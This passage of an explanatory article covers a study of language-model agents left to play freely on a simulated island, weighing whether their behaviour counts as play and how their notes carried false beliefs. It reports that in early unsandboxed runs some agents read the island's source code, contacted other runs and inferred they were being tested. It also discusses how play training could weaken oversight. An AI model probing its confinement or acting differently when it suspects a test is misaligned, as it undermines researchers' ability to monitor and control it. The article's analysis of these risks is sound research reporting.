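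It is useful for an agent to discover something the designers missed about the island, but a similar discovery about the sandbox that confines it could be dangerous. In early runs without a proper sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some also worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then isolated each agent from the other runs and the internet.

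### Does this count as play?

Cloos and colleagues found four signs of play in the agents' behaviour: the agents invented rules and challenges, returned to activities in new forms, engaged in make-believe, and pursued goals for their own sake while remaining ready to change them. The researchers leave open whether Eko enjoys anything.

It is less certain whether the agents were playing by Burghardt's criteria for animal play. Agent 12's figures clearly meet the requirement of repetition with variation. A sailboat made of cubes is also useless to Eko, but so is almost anything it does on the island, because it has no needs there. Burghardt also requires the animal to be relaxed, and nobody knows what that would mean for a language model. The requirement that play be voluntary or rewarding in itself is especially hard to apply, because the agents chose to bowl or juggle but often stopped until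 a program told them to carry on.

The standard instructions also described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so the agents may have been acting out a character. To test this, the researchers ran five more agents with shorter instructions that left out the description. These agents took up about the same range of activities, so the description was not necessary for variety. But the comparison did not cover signs of play or how much the agents learned.

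Even without the description, a language model has been trained on many texts about people who play basketball and build memorials. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned new facts about an unfamiliar world and later used them. That is good evidence of learning, but an agent acting out a curious character could learn the same facts.

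The choice of model made a large difference. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, received the full description but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and these agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. They also ran in different coding assistants, which may explain part of the difference. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play over the first ten hours.

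Those scores came from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which compared the agents' behaviour with examples of human play. The researchers removed the models' names from the records and instructed the judge not to count words without actions. But the judge read the agents' accounts of what they did, so it might rate a heap of cubes as more playful because the builder called it a memorial. It might also favour writing that resembles its own. Each score was a sum over all the episodes the judge found, so an agent could score higher just by doing more.

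A better test would be to show people replays of the agents' movements without the text, and to include some agents working on assigned tasks. If people could not tell which agents had tasks, the case for calling Eko's behaviour play would be much weaker.

### Losses that disappear and beliefs that last

In its fifth hour, agent 9 threw the ring too hard and lost it in the sea. The next reset brought the ring back, and the agent later used it as a basketball hoop. Without resets, the agent could have learned nothing more from the ring after that throw. A lost object was gone for at most the rest of the hour, so the agents could experiment with little risk.

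The agents also learned habits from this protection that would be dangerous elsewhere. An agent that falls off the island reappears at its starting point. Agent 9 used this to "wear" the ring, by placing it at the starting point, stepping off the edge and reappearing inside it. It recorded the trick as a technique, and its notes on a route down from a high platform include the remark "no fall damage". Both notes are correct on the island, but a robot that followed them on a real roof would be destroyed. Since the later tests took place on the same island, they could not show whether the agents would abandon such habits where falls do harm.

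The resets did not undo mistakes in the agents' files. Agent 12 concluded that jumping lifted it by only about two centimetres, marked this as "verified" and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. By giving up on climbing, it lost the chance to correct its belief. It never reached a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the later tests, although all twelve other agents recorded how to do so.

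Agent 7 wrote that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders of the experienced agents, but it built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased this belief. Its original mistake did no physical harm, but the explanation it wrote down made its later work worse.

Agent 10's juggling shows that an agent can correct its own notes. It had a reason to recheck them because its record was physically impossible, whereas agent 12's notes included an instruction to stop trying. An agent could guard against lasting errors by occasionally retesting its beliefs, including those marked as verified, where failure would do little harm. A person can also read written notes and delete the errors.

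Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they have found, because different agents made different mistakes. Agent 12 could then have learned to climb from any of the others. But sharing could spread a false belief to agents that would otherwise have discovered the truth, so it would work best if they tested each other's claims before relying on them.

### Self-direction and oversight

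Cloos and colleagues think agents could benefit from a period of play before they start work, much as people benefit from childhood. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the need to control agents. Play requires an agent to choose its own activities, and training it to do so might make it worse at following instructions and harder to oversee. Training for play alone could increase the risk, so they want developers to combine it with existing safety methods, additional monitoring and containment.

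They think an agent should be free to play in a suitable setting and follow instructions strictly everywhere else, such as on a road or in a factory, which they call "no place to improvise". Their example of a safe playground is their simulated world, which records everything an agent does.

This plan works only if the agent behaves differently in play and in real work, and it may not always be able to tell them apart. It could mistake a company's real database for a practice copy. Developers can reduce this danger by limiting what the agent can access. But if the agent takes its notes from play into real work, it also brings any false beliefs and reckless habits they contain. Erasing the notes would also erase everything useful the agent had learned, so someone would have to check which lessons are still true in real work.
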